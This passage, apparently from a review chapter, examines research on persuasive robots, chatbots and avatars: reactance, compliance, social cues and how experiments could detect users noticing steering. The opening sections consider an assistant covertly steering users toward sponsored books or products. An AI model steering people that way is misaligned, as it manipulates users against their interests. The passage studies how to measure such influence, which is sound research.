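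Having people choose before and after the advice would show whether they moved toward it or away from it. But making a first choice can lead people to defend it, and asking again may reveal the experiment's purpose. Some people also change their minds when they choose twice, so this design needs a control group that chooses twice without advice.

Researchers can let people keep or return a product to test whether the choice still suits them later. A higher return rate among buyers the assistant steered would suggest that it had sold them things they didn't want. A low rate is less informative, since people keep unwanted purchases to avoid the trouble of returning them.

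Researchers can measure detection by asking users whether the assistant was steering them. Some people will say yes about any assistant, so researchers also have to ask users of a neutral one. If 30% of steered users and 20% of the others say yes, then only 12.5% of steered users really noticed, assuming that those who noticed nothing still say yes 20% of the time. Mistaken suspicion among the remaining 87.5% would account for the other 17.5 percentage points. The detection rates in the book-choice experiment need a similar baseline before they can be read as the share of people who noticed the chatbot steering them.

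Asking users to name what the assistant was promoting is a stricter test, because a vague feeling that something was off doesn't count. Users can still guess correctly, especially if they name the last product the assistant mentioned, so the neutral group must answer the question too. The test also misses users who noticed the steering but forgot the product's name.

The last measure is to tell people how the assistant steered them and let them choose again. If they keep the promoted book after learning why the assistant recommended it, they have at least accepted it knowingly. Dropping it may undo the influence, but it may also be a reaction against the sponsorship that makes them give up a book they would have enjoyed. Fitzsimons and Lehmann's students turned towards a granola bar because a magazine had advised against it, and a disclosure could similarly turn readers away from a good book.

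Two comparison groups would help separate these explanations. In the first, some steered users would choose again without hearing about the steering, which would show how many people switch anyway. In the second, people who picked the same book with a neutral assistant would learn that the book's publisher pays for promotion. If 30% of steered users drop the book after the disclosure and 25% of the second group do, most of the switching probably reflects dislike of sponsorship. Even with these comparisons, keeping the book is weak evidence of agreement if the assistant made false claims about it that the disclosure did not correct.

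### Telling "no threat felt" from "nothing noticed"

Researchers need at least a threat scale, a detection test and a comparison with a neutral assistant. All four patterns below would produce the same low threat score.

| What happened | Naming the promoted option | Choice of the promoted option |
|---|---|---|
| Users noticed, felt no threat and went along | More often than the neutral group | More often than the neutral group |
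| Users noticed, felt no threat and ignored it | More often | No more often |
| Users noticed nothing and the steering worked | No more often | More often |
| Users noticed nothing and the steering failed | No more often | No more often |

The order of the questions matters, because asking about manipulation can create the suspicion it is supposed to measure. A user who was content with the salad may start to wonder about it after reading the word "manipulate". It is safer to record the choice first and then ask an open question, such as what the user thinks the assistant was trying to do. The threat and anger items, except the one on manipulation, can come next, followed by the direct questions about steering. The disclosure and the second choice come last. To measure how much suspicion the questions create, a researcher can give half the users the direct questions before the threat scale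 and compare the two groups' scores.

The patterns describe groups, which usually include both users who notice the influence and users who don't. If a quarter of users name the promoted book and its sales rise by 15 points, the extra buyers could be people who noticed, people who didn't, or some of each. Comparing the two kinds of user doesn't settle this, because those who notice may read more carefully or already distrust assistants, and might have chosen differently anyway. Researchers could instead warn a random selection of users beforehand that the assistant favours certain books. If the warning leads many more users to name the promoted book but its sales barely fall, the influence does not depend much on going unnoticed.

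## Laboratory experiments with persuasive robots

Around 2010, researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands began testing whether people resent a robot that tells them what to do. Jaap Ham worked on nearly all of the experiments that followed, including later ones in Malaysia. Many used similar robots, games and reactance scores, but some found that social cues increase reactance and others that they reduce it.

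### Advice at the washing machine

In *The Dominant Robot* (Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, 2010), people programmed a washing machine while a robot advised them in strongly or mildly threatening terms. The strongly threatening advice aroused more reactance and led people to do more to restore their freedom. The reactance they reported partly explained these efforts.

The researchers also varied whether the robot's goal matched the participant's. For instance, a user might want spotless clothes while the robot's goal is to save electricity. Participants reported the most anger when the robot both used threatening language and expressed a conflicting goal. An assistant that favours sponsored products also has a goal that conflicts with its users' goals, though they usually can't see it.

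The same three researchers then tested whether it matters that a robot gives the advice. In an online experiment published in 2011, people read advice on saving energy with a washing machine, either as text alone, beside a still picture of a robot, or beside a short film of the same robot. Both robot versions aroused more reactance than the text alone, and controlling language also increased reactance.

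This fits social agency theory, because the picture gave readers somebody to resent. But the robot was never in the room, and all three versions gave the advice as written text. Some readers may have found a robot beside laundry advice silly, or taken it for an advertisement. A fourth version with a picture of a washing machine would have helped separate these explanations. The result also doesn't show that the film aroused more reactance than the picture, which would be expected if reactance rises with every added cue.

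### A robot in the room

Later experiments used SociBot, a robot with a human-like head and an animated face projected onto it from behind. It can speak, blink, tilt its head and change its expression. The 2017 paper *Pardon the rude robot* reported the first results. Social cues reduced reactance to controlling language, contrary to the washing-machine study and social agency theory.

In a companion paper, *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language on Agent's Expertise*, Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2017) found that participants picked the robot with the most social cues as the most expert adviser but the text-only agent as the most trusted. This suggests that social cues can both help and harm an adviser. Participants may have trusted the text-only agent more because they suspected a plain machine of fewer motives.

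Two papers from 2018 each compared three advisers: one without a robot, a robot with minimal social cues, and a robot with enhanced social cues. In *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance*, the minimal robot had a human-like face, spoke and blinked. The enhanced robot also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with emotion. The researchers concluded that more cues cause more reactance, especially in people who feel involved in the task.

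*Poker Face Influence* (2018) used a decision-making game and also found that the minimal robot aroused less reactance than the enhanced one. But the minimal robot also aroused less reactance than the text, which should have aroused the least if every added cue increased reactance. Perhaps a voice and a calm face make advice more pleasant than a written instruction, while a moving, emotional face makes it seem more insistent. That is a guess made to fit the result, and none of the main theories predicts that the adviser with an intermediate number of cues would arouse the least reactance.

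### Praise for doing as one is told

By 2019 the researchers had moved from studying how many cues a robot shows to studying whether the cues respond to the user. In *Assessing the effect of persuasive robots interactive social cues* (2019), 21 people each met three versions of a persuasive robot. One moved its head and gave praise at random. Another copied the participant's head movements, and the third copied them and also gave praise at appropriate moments. The reactance score is the average of an anger rating from 1 to 5 and the number of negative thoughts a participant wrote down.

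| Robot | Anger | Negative thoughts | Reactance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random head movements and random praise | 2.57 | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| Head mimicry | 2.50 | 1.00 (implied by the score) | 1.75 |
| Head mimicry and well-timed praise | 2.52 | 0.62 | 1.57 |

The score fell by 0.41 between the first robot and the third. Negative thoughts accounted for 0.38 of that drop and anger for less than 0.03. People were about as annoyed with the responsive robot, but they wrote down fewer objections.

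Multiplying the averages by 21 gives group totals of 29, 21 and 13 negative thoughts. The main result therefore depends on a difference of 16 thoughts, and a few talkative participants could have supplied much of it. The researchers also averaged the raw numbers, so one extra negative thought raised a participant's score as much as a full point of anger. If they had standardised thoughts and anger first, the thoughts might have counted for more or less, depending on how widely they varied.

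Having all 21 participants meet all three robots provides more information than splitting them into three groups of seven, one for each robot. But participants can also more easily compare the robots and guess what the experiment is about.

The timing of the praise makes the result harder to interpret. The third robot praised participants only after they had complied, so people who ignored its advice heard less praise. Because it came afterwards, this praise rewarded people for giving in and did not soften a demand the way a polite request does. The first robot could congratulate people who had just rejected its advice, which might sound sarcastic or broken. Some of the difference between the two robots' scores may be due to this badly timed praise. The second robot, which gave no praise, scored between the other two, which fits this explanation.

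Participants liked the third robot best. They also found both robots that gave praise more trustworthy, even though one of them gave it at random and aroused the most reactance. The interactive cues did not increase compliance. People may easily fail to notice that a robot is copying their head movements, so mimicry would have been a good candidate for unnoticed influence if it had increased compliance. In this experiment, it seems to have earned the robot only some goodwill.

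A later experiment in Malaysia, reported in *Explication of Social Cues on Persuasive Robots for Mental Health Support* (Hafizalshah, 2024), varied praise and controlling language separately. Sixty young people played an exercise-themed game with eight challenge rooms while a small humanoid robot advised them in more or less controlling language, with or without praise. Neither cue affected compliance, and participants liked and trusted the robot in every version.

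Ghazali, Hafizalshah and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots as Decision-Making Companions*, appear to describe the same experiment. They recommend combining highly controlling language, for clarity, with praise to soften the tone. Their results offer little support for this advice, because people responded well to the robot regardless of its cues.

Failing to find an effect is not strong evidence either. An experiment comparing 30 people who hear forceful language with 30 who hear mild language has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the typical effect in pooled studies of messages.

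### The face that gives the order

The experiments described so far varied the number of cues the adviser had or how those cues worked. In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018) instead gave SociBot one of two faces and kept the rest of its behaviour the same. One face had upturned eyebrows and lips, features that people tend to trust in pictures of strangers. The other had eyebrows that pointed down and lips that curled down at the edges.

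The 72 participants, most of them in their twenties, had to mix a drink for an alien. They made ten choices, each with one right answer, and learned the answers only at the end. They started with 20 credits. Making a choice alone cost one credit, handing it to the robot cost two, and a correct choice earned four. Handing over a choice was worthwhile only if the robot was at least 25 percentage points more likely to be right than the participant. Participants didn't know what the alien liked or how often the robot would be right, so they had to rely largely on their impression of the robot.

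When participants asked for help, the robot answered with lines such as "You are obliged to pick the third design". The researchers chose this forceful style because it had increased compliance and reduced reactance in their earlier experiment. That result contradicts both washing-machine studies, so even the effect of wording is inconsistent across the series.

The average reactance score was 1.07 with the upturned face and 1.91 with the downturned one, a difference of more than one standard deviation. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of it came from anger, which was 1.46 points higher on the five-point scale with the downturned face. Negative thoughts did not differ significantly between the two faces.

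This is the reverse of the 2019 result, where thoughts changed and anger did not. In the Dillard and Shen model, the two should usually rise and fall together. Here a scowl seems to have produced anger and badly timed praise seems to have produced criticism, a difference that is hidden when anger and criticism are averaged. The researchers also used software to count participants' angry facial expressions, but they left the count out of the score because it made the score less reliable. The results therefore depend entirely on what participants were willing to report.

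Participants handed over an average of 5.31 of their ten choices to the robot with the upturned face and 4.25 to the other, a difference that only just reached significance. So the friendlier face increased reliance as well as reducing reactance. Reactance was almost completely unrelated to how often participants asked the robot for help, with a correlation of −0.02. In a sample of 72, a weak link in either direction is still possible, but anger is unlikely to explain most of the difference in reliance.

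Ghazali and colleagues concluded that the face affected reactance entirely through liking, because it no longer predicted reactance once they controlled for how much people liked the robot. Two problems weaken this evidence. The liking questionnaire included items on whether the robot was friendly and warm, but also on whether it was trustworthy, sincere and honest, and its scores correlated at 0.89 with those from the separate trust questionnaire, so the two measured nearly the same thing. People also rated their liking and their reactance after the same game, so annoyance at the robot's orders may have made them like it less.

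*Persuasive Robots Acceptance Model (PRAM)* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2020) later included liking, trust, compliance and reactance in a wider model, using a task in which SociBot advised people on donating to charity. Such a model can show which responses go together, but it has the same difficulty showing which came first.

Participants may also have reacted to the downturned face because it looked angry, which is a simpler explanation than untrustworthiness. They rated it as less attractive and less intelligent. A person who scowled while telling people what they must do would probably annoy them too. Neither face made the robot seem more human-like than the other. A cue can therefore change reactance a great deal without changing how human the robot seems, which is a problem for any theory that predicts reactance from human likeness alone.

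The study also varied whether the robot had the same gender as the participant. Its abstract reports more reactance to a robot of the opposite gender, but the overall scores were nearly identical, at 1.47 for the same gender and 1.52 for the opposite one. People did write more negative thoughts about a robot of the opposite gender (0.69 on average, compared with 0.31), but their anger was slightly, though not reliably, lower. In *Poker Face Influence*, an exploratory analysis suggested that reactance was lower when robot and user had different genders. The two findings conflict even though they come from the same group, robot and year, which is a good reason to discount both. They don't justify the face study's suggestion that designers match a robot's gender to its user's.

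### Animals that give no orders

In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents*, the animals did not speak, so they could not use words that threatened anyone's freedom. Sixteen students wore headsets that made a virtual dog, cat or horse appear on the floor of the real room. To get a student to throw away rubbish, the animal looked at the student, made a sound, walked to the rubbish and then looked from the rubbish to the bin. It also showed sadness or need. In a simpler version, a dog only barked.

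Between 14 and 16 students realised that the more expressive animals wanted the rubbish thrown away, but only three realised this with the barking dog. In another task, between eight and ten students fed the more expressive animals, and nobody fed the barking dog. Reactance was low in every version and did not differ significantly between versions in any task.

This is limited evidence of influence without resistance, because the experiment measured reactance with a single question about how much resistance students felt towards the animal's attempt to make them do the task. Thirteen of the 16 students who met the barking dog had not thought it wanted the rubbish thrown away, so their answers can't show that they found such an attempt inoffensive. Everyone also answered the same questions after every version, so from the second round onwards they had already learned from the questionnaire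 what the animals might want. With only 16 people, the experiment could detect only large differences in reactance.

The animals suggest another way to influence people without controlling language. An animal that looks hungry or troubled lets people decide whether to help, and they may feel that the idea was theirs. In earlier experiments with a virtual dog, sadness and confusion encouraged people to throw away rubbish, while anger could make the dog seem frightening. As with SociBot's two faces, the type of emotion seems to have mattered more than the presence of an expression.

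### Explaining the conflict

The table compares the experiments that varied an adviser's cues and found an effect on reactance.

| Experiment | Comparison | Reactance |
|---|---|---|
| Washing-machine advice, 2011 | Text with a robot's picture or film, or text alone | Higher with the robot |
| *Pardon the rude robot*, 2017 | Controlling language with more or fewer cues | Lower with more cues |
| *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* | No robot, minimal robot or enhanced robot | Higher with more cues |
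| *Poker Face Influence* | Text, minimal robot or enhanced robot | Lowest with the minimal robot |
| Robot faces, 2018 | Upturned or downturned face | Lower with the upturned face |
| Interactive cues, 2019 | Random or responsive cues | Lower with responsive cues |

The results may differ because the experiments had different starting points. Adding a robot to plain text introduces an adviser where there seemed to be none, which people may resent, whereas giving a scowling robot a pleasant face only improves an existing adviser. This would reconcile the 2011 result with the face study and the 2019 experiment. It cannot explain why text did worse than a minimal robot in *Poker Face Influence*, unless a robot that speaks differs in some important way from a picture beside a paragraph. It also cannot explain the disagreement over minimal and enhanced cues, because those experiments compared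 one robot with another.

The difference between fixed and responsive cues explains more. People expect a nod or a compliment to respond to something they did. A robot that moves and emotes regardless of what they do may seem fake or pushy, while one that responds may seem attentive. That would explain why enhanced cues increased reactance in 2018 and responsive cues reduced it in 2019. However, the 2019 experiment had no robot that kept still and gave no praise. Such a robot might have aroused less reactance than any of the three tested, in which case responsiveness would only have offset some of the reactance caused by the extra cues.

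The effect of friendly cues could also depend on wording. The politeness account predicts that these cues help most when the wording is forceful, while social agency theory predicts the opposite. The 2017 result fits the politeness account, and so does the large effect of SociBot's face, since the robot gave its advice forcefully throughout. But the face study can't show which account is right because it didn't test gentle wording. The Malaysian experiment varied the wording but was too small to settle the question.

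Involvement probably affects the size of these effects more than their direction. The face study threatened no important freedom, since the task concerned what an alien should drink, which few people have strong views about. The experimenter also told participants that the robot was on their team and that it was up to them whether to trust it, and they heard its orders only when they asked for help. These conditions were much gentler than those in the 2010 experiment, where the robot could express a goal that conflicted with the user's. Even so, SociBot's downturned face made people angry, so a trivial task doesn't rule out strong reactions. Low involvement could explain why an experiment finds a weak effect or none, but not why the same kind of cue increases reactance in one experiment and reduces it in another.

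Chance could account for some of the contradictions. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100 people per group, far more than the 2019 experiment, the Malaysian one or the animal study had. Small experiments miss many real effects, and the effects they do detect tend to look larger than they are. Researchers who measure anger, thoughts, trust, liking and compliance, and also compare men with women, will usually find some effect by chance. The reversal in the gender results may well be an example. Nearly all the robot studies also come from one group of collaborators, so the way they design or score experiments could affect the whole series.

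The evidence best supports two fairly modest conclusions. Threatening wording from a robot can make people angry and lead them to reassert their freedom, and a scowling robot that gives orders makes people much angrier than a pleasant one. There is much less evidence that human-like cues in general increase or reduce reactance. Responsiveness seems the most promising explanation for the conflicting findings, but the support for it comes mainly from the 16 written thoughts from 2019.

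The experiments provide better evidence about resistance than about unnoticed influence. Participants knew that SociBot was advising them, so those who followed its advice had at least noticed the attempt to influence them. Lower reactance also did not reliably lead to more compliance or reliance. Making a robot more pleasant may reduce complaints without increasing compliance, or it may increase reliance for reasons unrelated to the drop in anger.

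A better test would compare text, a still robot, a robot with fixed expressions and a robot with responsive ones, each tested with gentle and with forceful wording. With 100 people in each of the eight groups, it would need 800 participants, more than ten times as many as the face study had. It should report anger and negative thoughts separately, and let the responsive robot acknowledge a refusal as warmly as it praises compliance.

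## Experiments on compliance with human-like agents

*A persuasive robot to stimulate energy conservation* (2014) reports two experiments that also used the washing machine from the early robot studies, but measured people's energy use instead of their annoyance. Participants did washing tasks on a simulated machine and received either factual feedback on their energy use or social feedback, positive or negative, from a robot. In this line of research, negative social feedback could be a robot frowning and calling someone's energy consumption "terrible".

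In both experiments, social feedback changed behaviour more than factual feedback did. People also used less energy after negative feedback than after positive feedback, and the disapproving robot had the strongest effect. This may be partly because people who hear that they are using too much know they still need to cut back, while people who hear praise can reasonably carry on as before. But that applies to factual feedback too, so the robot seems to have added something, perhaps social pressure or just a voice that was harder to ignore.

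Midden and Ham tested whether the robot's influence depends on how much agency people ascribe to it. They told some participants that a human controlled the robot's feedback, others that the robot controlled it, and others that the feedback was random. Participants used less energy with the robot than with factual feedback, whatever they had been told. They had apparently understood what they were told, because they rated the robot lowest on agency when its feedback was described as random.

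Random criticism contains no information about people's laundry, so those who respond to it are not simply taking good advice. The result fits Reeves and Nass's view that people respond socially to machines regardless of what they believe about the machines. Agency may still matter, since the experiment may have missed a small difference between the three robots.

In the 2010 experiment on washing-machine advice, the most threatening wording aroused the most reactance, but in the energy experiments, participants saved the most energy when the feedback was harshest. The same person could respond both ways, choosing a cooler wash while resenting the robot for nagging, and an energy reading would not measure the resentment.

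### A small request before a larger one

The foot-in-the-door technique means making a small request before a larger one. In the classic demonstration from 1966, psychologists telephoned housewives and asked a few questions about household products. Three days later, they asked to send researchers to the women's homes for two hours to go through the cupboards. These women were twice as likely to agree as women who received only the second request. The usual explanation is that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour and like to stay consistent with it.

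A 2021 online experiment combined this technique with human-like cues in a bank's chatbot. The 153 German participants asked the chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. One version only answered the question, while the other also introduced itself as Alex, said "I", asked how the user was and responded to the reply. Half the participants then received a small request, to rate the chatbot from one to five stars. Finally, the chatbot asked everyone to fill in a questionnaire lasting five to seven minutes.

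The human-like cues multiplied the odds of agreeing to the questionnaire by about 4, and the star rating by about 2.5. Odds are the number of people who agree divided by the number who refuse, so an odds ratio of 4 does not mean that people were four times as likely to agree. If half the users of the plain chatbot would have agreed, the human-like cues would raise that share to 80%, and the star rating would raise it to about 71%.

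The star-rating result is weaker than it looks because the researchers removed 22 people who refused to give a rating. This is accepted practice in research on the technique, but people who won't click on a star probably won't volunteer for a questionnaire either, and the other group kept its equally unhelpful members. If each group had 90 people, and 60 in each would agree to the questionnaire with or without the small request, removing 22 refusers from one group would raise its agreement rate from 67% to 88%, an odds ratio of 3.75. This is the worst case, because it assumes that none of the 22 would have agreed to the questionnaire, but it shows that the exclusions alone could produce a larger effect than the one observed.

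This problem is less serious for the effect of the human-like cues. But Alex asked for feedback to improve itself, while the plain chatbot did so to improve the interaction in general. Some users may have agreed because a favour to Alex sounded more personal. The researchers also removed 97 people who failed checks on whether they had noticed the differences between versions, so the experiment provides little evidence about cues that users don't notice.

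Participants only had to agree to fill in the chatbot's questionnaire. The conversation then ended, and nobody had to complete it. *A Matter of Height* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which a robot carrying a tablet entered the room after participants were told the experiment was over. The tablet displayed an invitation to fill in a 300-question questionnaire, and the researchers counted how many questions each participant answered. People who agree just to be polite would probably stop early.

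The chatbot experiment did not measure reactance, but it did measure social presence, the sense of being in contact with someone. Social presence was higher with Alex and statistically accounted for much of the cues' effect. However, a stronger sense of presence did not make the foot-in-the-door technique work better. An experiment in a virtual world suggests that it might, because the technique's success there depended on whether the avatar making the request looked human or took the form of a flower, a balloon or a cube.

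*(Un-)persuasive robots* (Boos, Schauer and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on how a robot's human-like cues affect the technique. Research on compliance with robots more generally has produced mixed results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes earlier work in which people complied more often with a robot security guard when they perceived it as more human-like. Several other studies varied a robot's human likeness and found no significant effect on compliance. The difference may arise because people who have just obeyed a robot are more inclined to see it as human-like.

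Touch, a more specific cue, did have an effect in *The persuasive power of robot touch*. A robot asked people whether they were interested in a course, and those whose hand it touched while asking showed more interest. As with the bank's chatbot, complying required little more than an agreeable answer.

### Talking avatars and shopping choices

The largest of these experiments compared talking avatars with a text chatbot. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 people in the United States to one of six groups. Four groups each talked aloud with a different avatar: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed messages to the chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. The conversations were about packaging and sustainable consumption and lasted at least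 five minutes. All five agents could draw on the same facts about packaging and recycling.

Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two products in each of four categories: fruit, shampoo, snacks and soap. The products in each pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. Each participant's score was the number of times they chose the product with less packaging, from zero to four. The adjusted differences in the table account for starting scores and participants' characteristics.

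| Group | Average change in sustainable choices | Adjusted difference from no conversation: choices (0–4) | Adjusted difference from no conversation: green attitudes (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +1.00 | +0.49 | +0.36 |
| Greta Thunberg | +1.07 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Emma Watson | +0.89 | +0.48 | +0.14 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.94 | +0.40 | +0.06 |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| No conversation | +0.57 | – | – |

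People who had no conversation made an average of 0.57 more sustainable choices the second time, perhaps because the questions had drawn their attention to packaging. All four avatars produced significantly larger increases, adding about 0.4 to 0.6 more choices per person out of a possible four. They also outperformed the text chatbot by 0.40 to 0.60 choices per person, and did not differ significantly from one another. The text chatbot did no better than no conversation, so access to the facts was not enough to change people's choices.

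Attitudes changed less consistently. Compared with no conversation, only the whale significantly improved attitudes towards green consumption. None of the agents significantly changed beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies, or willingness to donate or share information. The unnamed woman therefore seems to have produced compliance without much change in the attitudes the researchers measured.

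The comparison between the avatar of an unnamed woman and the text chatbot comes closest to isolating the effect of a human-like form, because neither had a famous identity or a special persuasive strategy. But the avatar had a face and a synthetic voice, and participants spoke to it instead of typing. Any of these could have caused the difference of 0.40 choices. Saying "I could buy refills" aloud might commit people more than typing it, in which case a voice assistant with no face would work just as well. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need at least one group that talked to a voice alone and another that typed messages to an avatar.

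The two agents may also have said different things. A rule-based program found questions encouraging reflection in 84% of the text chatbot's passages but only 72% of the unnamed woman's. These figures are rough because nobody had checked the program against human judgement. Still, they illustrate Vonschallen and colleagues' warning that a generative agent's arguments can change when its form does. Credibility is a less likely explanation, because participants gave both agents an average credibility rating of 4.69 out of 7.

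About two months later, 287 participants returned. Some had completed another session with their agent in the meantime, so the follow-up does not show how long the effect of one conversation lasts. Only the whale group still made significantly more sustainable choices than the group without a conversation, with a difference of 0.66. Its advantage over the average of the other avatars was 0.33, which narrowly missed significance. The whale may be more memorable than a human avatar, but too few participants returned to settle this.

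Participants didn't buy anything, so choosing the soap with less packaging cost them nothing. They also made the choice soon after a conversation that had made the preferred answer fairly obvious. People who had come to care about packaging would have chosen that soap, but so would people who wanted to please the avatar or had guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge that spoken conversations may have increased this pressure to give the expected answer.

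None of the listed measures covered reactance, freedom threat or awareness of being steered. Most participants probably realised that an agent discussing packaging favoured less of it. If so, they noticed its influence and accepted it. They may not have realised how much the avatar's face or voice affected their choices. Some may even have resisted, since the average could rise by half a choice even if the avatar put some people off.

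### Tracing why a person did not comply

Counting how many people comply also doesn't show why the others didn't. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* (Boos, Herzog and colleagues, 2022) divides a person's response to a robot's cue into three steps, which are perceiving the cue, understanding it and deciding what to do. A cue is any signal the robot gives, such as a beep, a movement or a spoken request. Under this framework, only people who perceive and understand the cue can comply or show reactance. Anyone else who does what the cue was meant to prompt does so by coincidence.

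The probability of informed compliance is therefore the product of three probabilities:

P(perceives) × P(understands, having perceived) × P(complies, having understood)

Boos and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that signals to go first through a narrow passage. In a laboratory experiment, 97% of people perceived the cue, and all of those understood it. People in another study judged who should go first: 24% would let the robot pass if its task was about as urgent as their own, and 73% would if its task was slightly more urgent. Multiplying the three figures gives informed compliance of 23% (0.97 × 1.00 × 0.24) in the first case and 71% in the second. Almost all the refusals in this example happen when people decide whether to let the robot pass, so explaining why its task is urgent could raise compliance much more than a louder beep would.

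The remedy depends on why people don't comply. If they don't perceive a cue, the designer can make it more noticeable or use another channel, such as sound instead of light. If they misunderstand it, the robot can explain its request. If they understand and still refuse, Boos and colleagues suggest justifying the request, making the robot friendlier, or convincing people that its task is worthwhile. Most students who met the virtual barking dog did not realise what they were meant to do, so a friendlier dog would not necessarily have helped.

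Field researchers often can't question the people they observe, so the framework also offers a definition based on behaviour alone. A cue produces compliance if people take the desired action more often with it than without it, and reactance if they take it less often. This definition works best with a control group, such as the group in the avatar experiment that had no conversation. Boos and colleagues also suggest that about half of people will act in line with a cue that they neither notice nor understand. That estimate may be reasonable when two parties meet in a narrow passage, but it doesn't suit a task like answering 300 questions, which hardly anyone would do by coincidence.

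The behavioural definition also counts every informed refusal as reactance. In the passage example, the 76% who would not give way to a robot with an equally urgent task would count as reactant, although many might calmly think they had as much right to go first. Boos and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend asking people about anger and negative thoughts wherever possible. Without those questions, the framework's measure would be more accurately called "refusal".

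The framework is less suited to unnoticed influence. Boos and colleagues recommend that robots first try background cues, such as an early change of course, which people can respond to with little or no attention. They note that people may walk around an obstacle and not remember it later. But if a pedestrian steps aside without noticing the robot's change of course, the framework classes this as a coincidence, even though the robot caused it. The same would apply to a shopper who picks a product because of an assistant's wording without noticing any suggestion.

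### Compliance and resentment

People can comply with a request that they resent. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* reviews an experiment in which people assigned a tedious computer task protested significantly more when a robot was in charge than when a human was. Researchers who recorded only how much of the task people completed would have missed those protests. In the 2019 robot experiment, responsive cues reduced reactance without increasing compliance.

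One reason is that compliance depends on much more than how people feel about the request. Boos and colleagues cite a proposal that people's intention to comply with a robot depends on how polite it seems, what they would lose by refusing and what they would gain by complying. Of these, resentment is most closely tied to politeness. An angry person may still comply if they would lose a lot by refusing, and a mildly irritated person may not bother to refuse if complying costs nothing, as with the soap. An expensive or inconvenient request would make it easier to see whether resentment affects behaviour.

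The same cue can also increase compliance in one setting and lower people's opinion of the agent in another. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* reports that human-like robots in sales roles seemed less sincere, which affected consumers' attitudes and behaviour. Human-like cues increased compliance with the bank's chatbot, but it was asking for feedback, not selling anything. People might respond less favourably to a chatbot called Alex that recommended an expensive credit card, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict.

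There is little evidence so far that resentful users avoid the agent later. In the charity experiment behind the acceptance model for persuasive robots, neither compliance nor reactance significantly predicted whether people intended to use the robot again. The researchers suggested that participants had no reason to prefer one charity over the other, so they may have followed the robot's advice even if they had little interest in using it again.

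## Experiments on the tone and wording of chatbots

A text chatbot conveys warmth mostly through its words, and "warm" wording can mean three different things. Respect for choice means leaving the decision to the user, for example by suggesting a salad instead of ordering the user to eat one. Friendliness means greetings, emojis, jokes and expressions of concern. Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, means praising users or agreeing with them more than they deserve. Respect for choice and friendliness can occur separately, as when a curt doctor leaves a decision entirely to the patient or a charming salesman pressures a customer to buy. Most experiments on chatbots change more than one of the three at once, so it helps to look closely at the messages people received.

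### Commands, suggestions and slips

In the burger experiment, Cox and colleagues gave each of their 158 American participants one style of chatbot and two imagined situations. One situation mainly affected the participant (diet, sleep or money) and the other affected society (travel, saving water or voting). Participants typed in the plan given in each situation, and GPT-4o wrote the objection.

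The three styles were the same as for the burger. Someone planning to water the garden might receive the command "You should not use a hosepipe" or a slip such as "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean". Cox and colleagues call these slips "verbal leakage" because the speaker seems to let out a criticism by accident. Some polite replies began "I respect your choice, but have you considered". The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales and the share of written answers in which participants said they would change their plan.

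| Measure | Command | Polite suggestion | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom threat | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would change the plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Of the three styles, the polite chatbot provoked the least anger and seemed the least threatening to participants' freedom. It was also rated the most persuasive, although its score was still below the midpoint of the scale. Many participants found it bland, and one said they would "probably just forget about it". The three styles were about equally good at making people stop and think, so the blandness did no obvious harm in a single exchange, though it might matter more to someone who hears the same suggestion every evening.

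The slips made the chatbot seem more human, but participants found them as threatening to their freedom as the commands. Some participants enjoyed the slips and compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend, while others felt judged. One wrote, "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it." The slips usually contained a criticism, such as calling the television "less necessary", so the experiment can't show whether people objected to the hesitation or to the disapproval. It does show that criticism can still feel threatening when a chatbot has a human manner and ends politely.

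The commands provoked some open defiance. One participant knew the chatbot was right to tell them to go to bed, but said it "made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm". Commands were also less persuasive in the societal situations (2.39) than in the personal ones (2.84). A participant who had imagined skipping a vote wrote that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me". The difference between the situations fits Brehm's view that people defend important freedoms more strongly, although people may also think that a chatbot shouldn't involve itself in voting.

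The statistical analysis wrongly treats the 316 sets of ratings as coming from 316 people, when each of the 158 participants supplied two. Two ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than ratings from two different people. In the worst case, where everyone gave the same ratings twice, the test statistics for comparing styles would be about half as large as reported. The differences between commands and polite suggestions in freedom threat, anger and persuasiveness would still be significant, but the extra guilt from slips and their advantage over commands in persuasiveness might not be.

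The imagined situations are a bigger limitation. In the dinner scenario, participants imagined that they had high blood pressure and had already decided to eat better, so the chatbot was reminding them of their own goal. Someone who had asked only where to order a burger might find even the polite version irritating.

Some of the difference in people's intentions may come from the reasons the polite chatbot gave rather than from its politeness. The researchers told the direct chatbot that it need not give reasons, but did not tell the other two this. Polite messages could therefore mention that a meal would be healthier or that a train would produce less carbon.

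### "Must", "might" and the weather

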